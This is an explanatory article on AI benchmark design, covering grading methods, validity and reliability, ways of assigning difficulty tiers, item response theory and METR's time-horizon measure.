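# How AI benchmarks are designed: complexity tiers and grading methods

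## What is an AI benchmark made of?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks together with a rule for scoring the answers, so that people can compare models by their scores. Benchmarks are older than chatbots. Hu (2026), in *AI Model Evaluation*, names the UCI Machine Learning Repository as one of the first central collections of shared test data, and ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures from 2009, as a well-known early example of a modern benchmark. The programs of that period mostly did one job each. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, accepts any task that can be put into words, so its benchmarks now range from school arithmetic to medical advice to software repair.

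The smallest part of a benchmark is the item, which is one question or task. Most items come with an answer key, which is either a reference answer or a set of tests that a good answer has to pass. A grader turns the model's answer into a score. The grader can be a program, a person or a second language model, called a model judge. A metric then summarises the scores over all the items. The most common metric is accuracy, the share of items the model got right.

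Large benchmarks often need an extra step to combine their scores, because their parts do not share a metric. BIG-Bench, for example, has 204 tasks from more than 400 contributors, each with a primary metric and two reference scores, one low and one high (Wolfe, *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*). The designers use these to put every task on a common scale, then average the results into one score between 0 and 100.

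### One item, from question to score

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One of its high-school mathematics items asks how many ways there are to put four distinguishable balls into two indistinguishable boxes. The options are 7, 11, 16 and 8, and the answer key is D, for 8. (Seven ways split the balls into two groups, and one more puts all four in the same box. Anyone who forgets that a box may stay empty will pick A.)

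In a tutorial on evaluation, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka ran this item on a very small open model, Qwen3 0.6B. His program prints the question, the four lettered options and then the word "Answer:" to encourage the model to reply with a single letter. The model produces up to eight tokens, or fragments of text. The program finds the first A, B, C or D in them and compares that letter with the key. Here the letter was wrong, so the item scored zero. The program repeats this for all 270 items in the subject, and the share of matches is the model's accuracy. Random guessing would score about 25%.

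Even here, the score depends on the grader as well as the model. Raschka's program, simplified for teaching, records the first A, B, C or D in the reply, whether capital or lowercase. If a model replied "The answer is D", the program would record an A because of the "a" in "answer". Other versions of the same test avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each option, and they can give the same model a different score on the same questions.

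### Validity and reliability

People read the score on a task like the balls in boxes as evidence of a more general ability, such as mathematical reasoning. The ability a benchmark is meant to measure is called the construct, and it can't be observed directly. Hu gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a model can do maths, chooses the multiplication of three-digit numbers as the task, and writes 1,000 items of the form "Calculate X * Y =". The resulting accuracy measures how well the model does these multiplications, but it doesn't necessarily show how good the model is at maths in general, since a model could get all 1,000 right and know no geometry.

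Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of Truong and Koyejo's *AI Measurement Science* (2026), uses a strict definition, under which the construct must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. The chapter describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs. Its items come from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top models are the ones whose training data included that site. The scores are repeatable, but they measure memory of particular solutions.

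Scores alone cannot show whether a model has memorised the answers or has the skill, because both can produce the same pattern of right answers. A claim of validity therefore needs several kinds of evidence. Experts can check whether the items cover the construct. Researchers can check whether models that do well on one mathematics benchmark also do well on another, and whether the scores predict anything outside the test. Without such evidence, it is easy to claim more than the data support. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) objects to the use of results on narrow tests, such as graduate-level exam questions, to support claims of general reasoning. Scores can also understate a model's ability, for example when it fails because it could not follow the required answer format.

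Reliability is a more modest property. It asks whether a repeat of the measurement would give the same score. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable, though inaccurate, and the imaginary coding benchmark is reliable in just this way. The reverse combination does not occur. If the scores jump about at random, they cannot be measuring anything about the model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* lists four main causes of instability:

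- the wording and layout of the prompt
- the randomness with which models generate text
- disagreement between graders
- the luck of which items the designers happened to include

The sampling error from using a limited number of items is easy to estimate. If a model gets a share *s* of *n* items right, the standard error of its score is roughly √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For a score of 80% on 200 items, that is 2.8 percentage points, so a lead of two or three points over another model is weak evidence that the leading model is better. Adding items reduces this error but doesn't reduce disagreement between graders.

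### Complexity and difficulty

It is useful to distinguish a benchmark task's complexity from its difficulty. Complexity is how many steps, parts or kinds of knowledge the task requires, and difficulty is how likely a given group of people or models is to fail it. For example, recalling an obscure date takes one step, but almost everybody gets it wrong. Adding a column of 500 numbers takes hundreds of steps, yet a pocket calculator can add them correctly.

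GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows how much a question's difficulty depends on who answers it. According to figures that Wolfe quotes, people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, even with free use of the web and more than half an hour per question on average. That is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The gap was wider on MMLU, where untrained online workers scored 34.5% and experts an estimated 89.8%.

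Difficulty also changes over time as models improve, even though the tasks stay equally complex. BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 BIG-Bench tasks that researchers picked because models did worse on them than the average human rater. By early 2025, the top models had nearly perfect scores.

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close together, or so near the maximum, that it no longer distinguishes between them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap expected from measurement error alone, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. They use a separate term, stagnation, for benchmarks on which the top models are tied well below the maximum score.

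Contamination occurs when a benchmark's items or answers appear in a model's training data, so the model may answer correctly from memory. Outsiders can rarely rule this out because training sets are enormous and often secret.

### Complexity against grading

What a benchmark score means depends heavily on two design choices, how complex the tasks are and how the answers are graded. There are three broad kinds of grading. An automatic check compares the answer with a key or runs tests on it. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, which a person or a model judge applies one by one. In an overall judgment, the grader assesses the answer as a whole. School examiners have long distinguished between the last two, which the *Assessment Glossary* from NCME, a US association for educational measurement, calls analytic and holistic scoring.

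| | Automatic check | Rubric | Overall human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single-step recall** | MMLU | – | – |
| **Multi-step problem** | GSM8K | HealthBench | LM Arena |
| **Long project** | SWE-bench | PaperBench | GDPval |

GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems with short answers. HealthBench scores replies to health questions against criteria written by doctors. On LM Arena, users see two models' answers side by side and vote for one. SWE-bench has a model fix real software, then runs the project's tests on the result. PaperBench tests whether a model can reproduce a machine-learning paper. In GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with that of someone in their field.

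The placement of benchmarks in the table is rough. MMLU mostly tests recall, but its question about balls and boxes takes some reasoning. LM Arena accepts whatever its users type, and many SWE-bench repairs are small for a "project". Two cells are empty because a recall question normally has a short right answer, which can be graded without a panel of judges.

Longer and more open tasks tend not to have a single checkable answer. Unlike the problem of counting the ways to put balls in boxes, a request for a market report has many good answers, and no string of text appears in all of them. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and their testing bodies, connects open-ended evaluation with fields that do not divide into discrete tasks or where objective grading criteria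 are hard to define. The network also warns that designers who decide to automate grading come under pressure to choose constructs that a machine can score, and that a convenient proxy may replace the ability they meant to measure. RAND, a US research institute, describes open-ended evaluation as often held back by naive automatic metrics or costly human grading.

More complex tasks tend to be harder to grade automatically, but there are exceptions in both directions. FrontierMath contains research-level mathematics problems that can occupy a specialist for days, yet each ends in a number or some other exact object that a program can verify. The program checks only that final object, not the reasoning behind it. Software is a partial exception, since tests can check a large piece of work but sometimes reject solutions that function correctly. In the other direction, a task as small as writing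 a four-line poem has no answer key.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study so far of how well designers connect their scores to their constructs. It started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, screened the abstracts and left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those articles and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

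The expert reviewers described each benchmark with a common questionnaire. It covered what the designers claimed to measure (the construct), which tasks and metric they used, and what they concluded from the scores. GSM8K's construct, for example, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is answering grade-school word problems, and its metric is an exact match with the answer key. To test the questionnaire, the team had 46 articles reviewed twice. Agreement between the two reviews averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is moderate at best. Reviewers often described the same benchmark differently, so the percentages below are approximate.

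| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence that it measures it | 53.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Grades by exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Uses a model judge, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Uses human ratings, at least in part | 13.0% |

The first figure looks better than it is, because about half of the definitions concern ideas with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". The third is the most troubling, because without an estimate of uncertainty a reader cannot tell a real lead from the kind of two-point gap worked out above. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and exact matching was by far the most common grading method. This is what one would expect if designers choose tasks that are easy to grade, although a survey of finished benchmarks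 cannot prove that they do. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should:

1. define what they are measuring
2. keep other abilities, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score
3. choose items that represent the whole range of the task
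4. state the limits of any reused data
5. prepare for contamination, for instance by holding some items back
6. use statistics to compare models
7. study the errors that models make
8. argue openly for the benchmark's validity

The third is easy to break without noticing. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark built from these problems provides little evidence of how well a model handles large numbers.

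GSM8K meets some of the checklist's criteria but not others. Its designers wrote the problems from scratch, defined their scope and reported variation over repeated runs, but they did no error analysis and held back no items. Later models did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests contamination. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, but they doubt that the same score measures logical reasoning.

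## How do designers assign questions to difficulty tiers?

Many benchmarks sort their questions into labelled tiers, such as "high school", "hard" or "Level 3". Designers usually assign these labels before any model has tried the questions, so the labels are usually not based on measured difficulty. Some designers copy the label from a school exam, while others ask an expert or count the steps in a solution. Because these methods differ so much, the same question can be in the lowest tier of one benchmark and a middle tier of another.

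### School levels and competition ranks

The easiest method is to copy a label from the question's source. MMLU does this with school levels. Of its 57 subjects, 25 have a level in their name: one elementary, 14 high school, six college and four professional. The level reflects the exam behind the questions. High-school psychology resembles the American Advanced Placement exam, for instance, while professional psychology uses practice questions for the psychologists' licensing exam. The other 32 subjects, including astronomy, virology and moral disputes, have no level.

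A school level shows when people usually learn a topic, but it is only loosely related to how hard the questions are. In 2020 the language model GPT-3 did better on MMLU's college mathematics questions than on the elementary ones, which involve more arithmetic.

MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions, takes its five difficulty levels from Art of Problem Solving, a company that prepares students for such competitions. Level 1 problems are the ones people find easiest in a subject, and Level 5 problems are the ones they find hardest. Each of the seven subjects has its own scale, so a Level 5 problem in prealgebra may be much easier than a Level 5 problem in number theory.

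Other scales cover many competitions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used two of them to analyse how models did in 2025 competitions. One is a 10-point scale, also from Art of Problem Solving. The other is the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale, which the US team coach Evan Chen maintains. It makes finer distinctions among the hardest problems.

A single rank still doesn't show why a problem is hard. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* makes this point about AIME, the American mathematics competition. Its author, who has helped choose problems for other competitions, finds that the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems. The hard part is finishing the calculation correctly in about 12 minutes. Problems that ask for a proof usually need more complex ideas. A model that calculates quickly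 and accurately could therefore do well on one hard problem and badly on another of the same rank.

### Expert rating

Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems from scratch, so its four tiers depend on expert judgment rather than an existing exam level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Since a correction in June 2026, the benchmark has had 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

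In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI found that models had solved a larger share of the questions in the lower tiers, which fits the tiers' order. But each tier covers a wide range of difficulty, which complicated Epoch AI's attempt to compare people with models.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* estimates how teams of people who worked on a selection of FrontierMath problems in a competition would score on the whole benchmark. It weights the results for each tier by that tier's share of the benchmark, which gives the average team a score of about 30%. The same method gives the model o4-mini about 37%, although it scored only 19% on the full benchmark. One possible explanation is that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than most others in those tiers. If so, the tier labels were too coarse to make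 the two sets of problems comparable.

### Steps and tools

GAIA is a benchmark for AI assistants that can use tools such as a web browser. The people who wrote its 466 questions also recorded the steps they took to answer them and the tools they needed. Three levels follow, roughly, from those records:

- **Level 1:** no tools, or one tool and no more than five steps
- **Level 2:** about five to ten steps, with a combination of tools
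- **Level 3:** any number of steps and any number of tools

A typical Level 1 question asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial, as listed on a US government website. Answering it takes a browser and a few clicks.

Counting steps is more objective than asking for an opinion, but the count describes only one person's route to the answer. GAIA acknowledges that a question may have several routes and that "step" has no single definition. A question that took its writer eight steps stays at Level 2 even if a model can answer it in one because a search engine displays the answer on its results page.

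### Puzzles with adjustable size

Designers can avoid judging questions one by one if a program generates them. ZebraLogic consists of 1,000 logic puzzles about a row of houses. Each house has a different occupant, pet, drink and so on, and the solver uses a list of clues to work out what belongs where. With *N* houses, the values of each attribute can be arranged in *N*! ways (*N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 1). With *M* attributes, there are (*N*!)^*M* possible arrangements. Each of ZebraLogic's four tiers covers a range of this number.

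| Tier | Possible arrangements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Under 1,000 | 2 houses, 2 attributes: 4 |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 million | 4 houses, 4 attributes: 331,776 |
| Large | 1 million to 10 billion | 5 houses, 4 attributes: about 207 million |
| Extra large | 10 billion or more | 6 houses, 6 attributes: about 1.4 × 10^17 |

Some BIG-Bench Hard tasks use a simpler version of the same idea and come in fixed sizes. In one, the model must work out the order of three, five or seven objects, such as birds on a branch. The number of possible orders rises from 6 for three objects to 5,040 for seven.

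Sorting puzzles by the number of possible arrangements is the most exact of the rules, since anyone can recompute the tier. It also lets designers make new puzzles of the same size if the old ones leak into training data. But a good solver doesn't try every arrangement. A clue such as "the cat is in the third house" removes most of the possibilities, so a big puzzle with direct clues can be easier than a small one with indirect clues. ZebraLogic therefore also counts the dead ends that a standard logic-solving program runs into.

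### Kinds of thinking

Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers have used since the 1950s to plan lessons and exams, sorts tasks by the kind of thinking they require. A 2001 revision has six levels, from remembering a fact to creating something new. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses the taxonomy in a system called FLAME, where one language model writes multiple-choice questions from textbook chapters and another checks them. Each question gets a Bloom level and a difficulty label, but FLAME allows only some combinations of the two.

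| Bloom level | What the question asks for | Difficulty labels allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Recall facts and terms | Easy |
| Understand | Explain an idea | Easy, Medium |
| Apply | Use a method in a new but familiar situation | Easy, Medium, Hard |
| Analyse | Break information into parts and find relationships | Medium, Hard |
| Evaluate | Judge against criteria | Medium, Hard |
| Create | Combine elements into something new | Medium, Hard |

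In early trials, the easy and medium questions were mostly straightforward tasks, such as recalling a definition, and did little to distinguish between the models. The team therefore kept only hard questions at the top four Bloom levels. The final benchmarks have 1,854 questions on machine learning and finance, all labeled "hard". This makes sense if the aim is to rank strong models, but it means the team chose which tiers to keep based on model results and removed the easy questions that could show where a weak model starts to fail.

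The "hard" label partly reflected the instructions given to the question-writing model, which were to write questions that combined several concepts and required at least four to six connected reasoning steps. Human experts who worked through samples of the questions found that the actual difficulty ranged from easy to hard.

Questions at higher Bloom levels were not consistently harder either. On corporate finance, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered 49% of the "apply" questions correctly, 63% of "analyse", 79% of "evaluate" and 56% of "create". On machine learning, GPT-5.4 did best on "create", at 91%, and worst on "apply", at 84%. The multiple-choice format may partly explain this, because a model choosing from five options only has to recognise the right design, not create one. A long calculation can also be harder than a simple judgment, even though Bloom's taxonomy places "apply" two levels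 below "evaluate".

FLAME could also have set difficulty through how it builds each question, as ZebraLogic does. Before writing a question, FLAME lays out the solution as a graph of intermediate results, and a longer or wider graph gives a more complex question. Islam and colleagues did not explore this much because the default questions were already challenging.

### One question under five rules

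The MMLU question about putting four distinguishable balls into two indistinguishable boxes shows how much a question's tier can depend on the rule used. MMLU labels the question "high school". The other placements below come from applying each benchmark's rule by analogy.

| Rule | Where the question lands | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| School level (MMLU) | Second of four levels | It belongs to high-school mathematics |
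| Expert rating (FrontierMath) | Below the lowest tier | Tier 1 starts with undergraduate problems |
| Steps and tools (GAIA) | Lowest of three levels | It takes three short cases and no tools |
| Size (ZebraLogic) | Lowest of four tiers | There are only 8 arrangements |
| Kind of thinking (FLAME) | "Apply", third of six levels | It uses a known method on a new example |

Even these placements can change. A student who has memorised the formula for this type of problem, 2^(*n* − 1) for *n* balls, only has to remember it, which moves the question down to the lowest Bloom level. Using 40 balls instead of four raises the number of arrangements to about 550 billion and moves the question to ZebraLogic's top tier, although it is hardly any harder for someone who knows the formula.

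### How well do experts agree?

If a tier depends on expert opinion, a second expert should give roughly the same label. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. They built MedQADE, a benchmark of 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Physicians marked each answer from five language models as correct or incorrect and rated each question as easy, medium or hard.

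All ten physicians rated a shared set of 200 questions. The team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the disagreement among the physicians and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For difficulty ratings, a disagreement between "easy" and "hard" counted four times as much as one between neighbouring labels.

| What the physicians judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
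|---|---|
| Whether an answer was correct | 0.598 |
| How hard the question was | 0.208 |

The physicians' disagreement about correctness was about 40% of what chance would produce, and their disagreement about difficulty was about 79%. For correctness, the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of physicians, a related measure of agreement, was 0.612. The two percentages aren't perfectly comparable, because the difficulty scale had three labels and the correctness scale had two. The physicians also had a reference answer when they judged correctness, but no such guide for difficulty. They did not discuss their ratings or practise together first.

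Specialisation may explain some of the disagreement. Most of the physicians work in neurology departments, and a question about the nervous system that seems routine to them could seem hard to a paediatrician. The physicians also declined to judge answers more often on questions with high difficulty ratings, which suggests that some questions were rated hard because they were outside the rater's field.

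Despite this, noisy individual ratings still tracked difficulty on average over thousands of questions. Philipp and colleagues averaged the ratings for each question and divided the questions into four tiers. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 75.9% of the time in the easiest tier and 47.3% in the hardest.

The tier of any single question is much less certain. Outside the shared set, most questions had ratings from only two physicians. If one chose "easy" and the other "hard", the average was the same as if both had chosen "medium", so the question went into the same tier. MedQADE's tiers are good enough for comparing a model's accuracy on easier and harder groups of questions, but not for supporting a claim about a single question.

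### Should tiers depend on the task alone?

Designers can instead assign tiers by results, labeling an item "hard" if models get it wrong. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) object in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* that this is circular. If "hard" means that models fail, then models do worse on hard items by definition, which doesn't explain what makes the items hard. The tiers can also shift when someone adds a new model.

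Their benchmark, Bio-VQA, asks models that can read images to identify organisms in photographs. It fixes the difficulty of these questions from the biological family tree and the answer key, before any model is scored, and uses two rules:

- **Open questions:** The tier depends on how many photographs of the organism's group appear in a large catalogue. The most photographed third is easy and the least photographed third is hard.
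- **Multiple-choice questions:** The tier depends on the wrong option most closely related to the right one. For a question about a species, an option from the same genus makes it hard, and one from the same family but a different genus makes it medium. If all the wrong options are more distant, it is easy.

One of their examples is a photograph of the lizard *Zootoca vivipara*. The wrong options are an animal from the same family, one from the same class and one from a different phylum, so the question is rated medium. If a species from the same genus replaces the closest option, the question becomes hard, though the photograph and the right answer stay the same. The question about balls and boxes is similar. People who forget about the empty box get 7, which is one of the wrong options. If 70 replaced it, they would not find their answer on the list and might think again.

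Another part of Bio-VQA asks whether two photographs show the same individual animal, and there Rayeed and colleagues used a vision model, DINOv2, to find pairs that look alike. The catalogue rule also depends on a prediction about models, which results can prove wrong. A photograph of a rare moss is no more complex than one of a sparrow, so the rule works, if it does, because a model has probably seen fewer pictures of the moss in training.

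Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *EIP*, which describes difficulty as "not an inherent property" of a question. Their method counts a question as hard if even strong models fail it. The two views are partly about different things, since most of *Bio-VQA*'s rules describe the task, while *EIP* measures how likely a group of models is to fail. The circularity becomes a problem when designers use the same models to set the tiers that they later test. They can avoid this by setting the tiers with one group of models and testing another.

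The best argument for looking at results is that designers' intuitions about difficulty come from what people find hard, which need not be hard for models. *Repairs in a Block World* (2024) tested this with dialogues in which a user corrects a misunderstanding about which block to move and where to put it. Two people attempted each item. For the choice of block, an item was easy if both were right, medium if one was and hard if neither was. The models' performance varied less across the three levels than the people's. The models did much worse than people on the easier items and better on the hardest.

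Some of that contrast is built into the rule. Both people chose the right block on every easy item and the wrong one on every hard item, because that is how the study defined the levels. No model could therefore choose blocks better than they did on the easy items or worse on the hard ones. This is the same circularity that Rayeed and colleagues describe, with people in place of models. The models' scores changed less from level to level, which is more informative because the rule did not guarantee it. To measure how much better or worse the models were than people, the study would have needed two new people to attempt the same items.

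## How is difficulty measured from human times and model results?

The simplest way to measure an item's difficulty from model results is to calculate how often models get it wrong, but this failure rate depends on which models took the test. Suppose two weak models attempt one item, two strong models attempt another, and half of the attempts at each item fail. Both items have the same failure rate, although the second is harder.

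### Item response theory

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this problem by estimating the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each test-taker one number for ability and each item one number for difficulty, both on the same scale. The chance of a right answer depends only on the difference:

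P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Suppose the two weak models have abilities of −2 and 0, and the two strong ones have abilities of 1 and 3. The weak pair's item must have a difficulty of −1, because the formula gives one model a 27% chance and the other a 73% chance, which average to 50%. By the same reasoning, the strong pair's item has a difficulty of 2. A fifth model with an ability of 1 should get the weak pair's item right 88% of the time and the strong pair's item right 27% of the time.

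Nobody knows the abilities in advance, so a program estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain the whole table of right and wrong answers. This works only if the groups overlap. If no model had attempted both items, and no other items connected the two pairs of models, the data would not show which pair was stronger.

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prefer item response theory to the failure rate because difficulty should also reflect the capability of the models that solve or fail an item. The one-parameter formula only partly achieves this. If every model attempts every item equally often, an item's estimated difficulty depends only on its total number of right answers, so the items rank in the same order as they would by failure rate.

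Even then, the formula spaces items differently than failure rates do. For a model with an ability of 0, raising the difficulty from 0 to 1 raises the failure rate from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 2 to 3 only raises the failure rate from 88% to 95%. Failure rates therefore place the hardest items closer together than the formula does, and the easiest items too. If every model fails an item, no method can measure its difficulty precisely, because the results show only that it is harder than the others.

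Multiple-choice items need an adjustment because a model that knows nothing will still pick the right option sometimes. The usual fix is a guessing parameter, *c*, which sets a floor under the curve:

P(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(ability − difficulty)

With four answer options, the guessing parameter *c* is 0.25. On GPQA, experts scored 65% and skilled outsiders scored 34%. If we treat the benchmark as one average question, the formula without *c* puts the two groups 1.3 units apart. Including *c* widens the gap to 2.1 units, because most of the outsiders' 34% could have come from luck.

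The one-parameter model also assumes that a stronger AI model has a better chance of answering each item correctly. Real models violate this assumption. GPT-3, for instance, did better on college mathematics than on elementary mathematics, although most people find college mathematics harder. Extended versions of the theory give each item its own slope or each model several abilities, but they need more data and are harder to interpret.

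### Tiers based on model results

Item response theory produces a continuous scale, so a designer who wants tiers must choose cutoffs. Under one possible rule, an item is easy if a reference model has at least a 73% chance of solving it, hard if the chance is 27% or less, and medium otherwise. For a reference model with an ability of 0, the cutoffs are difficulties of −1 and 1. An item at 0.95 is then medium and an item at 1.05 is hard, although the model's chances of solving them differ by only two percentage points.

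LongBench Pro, a benchmark of 1,500 questions about long documents in English and Chinese, has four difficulty levels based on how well models performed. Rayeed and colleagues complain that such tiers can shift when someone adds a new model, but this applies mainly to tiers based on raw failure rates. If someone adds ten strong models, every failure rate falls and some "hard" items become "medium". In item response theory, the new models get high ability estimates, and the items' difficulty estimates stay roughly the same.

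The reference group still needs models of varied ability. If all its models are strong, they will solve every easy item, and the results can't show which of those items is easiest. For most of the benchmarks they studied, Sun and colleagues used 12 language models from across a public ranking, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. Each model attempted each item up to 32 times. The difficulty estimates stayed stable when the team left out one model at a time.

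### METR's time horizon

In the one-parameter model, a test-taker's ability equals the difficulty of the items it gets right half the time. But the scale has no units, and an ability of 1.7 means little to anyone outside the analysis. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty on a more familiar scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%.

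Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. For each model, they fit this curve:

P(success) = σ(*a* − *k* × log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the human time, *a* reflects the model's ability, and *k* is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The curve closely resembles the one-parameter formula, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The chance of success is 50% when *a* = *k* × log₂ *t*, so the horizon is 2^(*a*/*k*). Because of the logarithm, going from two minutes to four adds as much difficulty as going from two hours to four.

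A hypothetical model with a horizon of one hour and a *k* of 0.7 has a 67% chance of success on a 30-minute task and a 33% chance on a two-hour task. Its chance of success is 80% on a task of about 15 minutes, which is its 80% horizon.

The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve, so they aren't independent measurements. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) points out that if a model improves on very long tasks that it usually fails, the curve gets flatter, which can lower the model's 80% horizon even though it hasn't become worse at any task.

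#### How METR times people

Most of the human times come from contractors who average about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these contractors generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A program checks whether they succeeded.

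METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting the result back to a time. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task's human time is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 70. If a fourth person gives up after three hours, that attempt doesn't count.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the typical task has about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement, for example because too few people succeeded, so it relied on an expert's estimate.

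The contractors start each task without background knowledge. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, since each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though people often misread it as the time a model can work on its own. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, and the success rate on individual tasks can vary widely. GPT-5, for example, had an estimated horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.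 Human time therefore leaves out much of what makes a particular task hard for a model.

#### Longer tasks and less certain times

In early 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. As models improved, METR needed longer tasks. It released a larger set in January 2026, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares this set with the original.

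| | Original set | January 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The new set more than doubled the number of long tasks, to 31, but only five of them had measured human times. It also changed the results for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35%, which made progress look faster. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of choosing tasks without rigid criteria. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, but those margins were wide.

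The larger set was nearly saturated within weeks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. When a model completes nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate where its success rate starts to fall, so the curve has to extend beyond the data.

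The choice of statistical method also matters more at this end of the scale. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

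METR released a major update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results on tasks relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks with much longer estimated human times and more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgment, where models remain weaker. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

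A working week is roughly 40 hours, well above the old 16-hour limit. Timing several skilled people on such a long task is expensive, so estimates matter more as tasks get longer. These estimates can be far off. Alexander Barry, who has analysed the data for METR, recalls hearing about a comparison on tasks with both estimated and measured times, in which only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured average. That is a loose standard, since a 30-hour estimate would meet it if people took anywhere from 10 to 90 hours.

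### How well does human time track difficulty?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks with results from 26 models. They replaced the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that could rise quickly, slowly or hardly at all.

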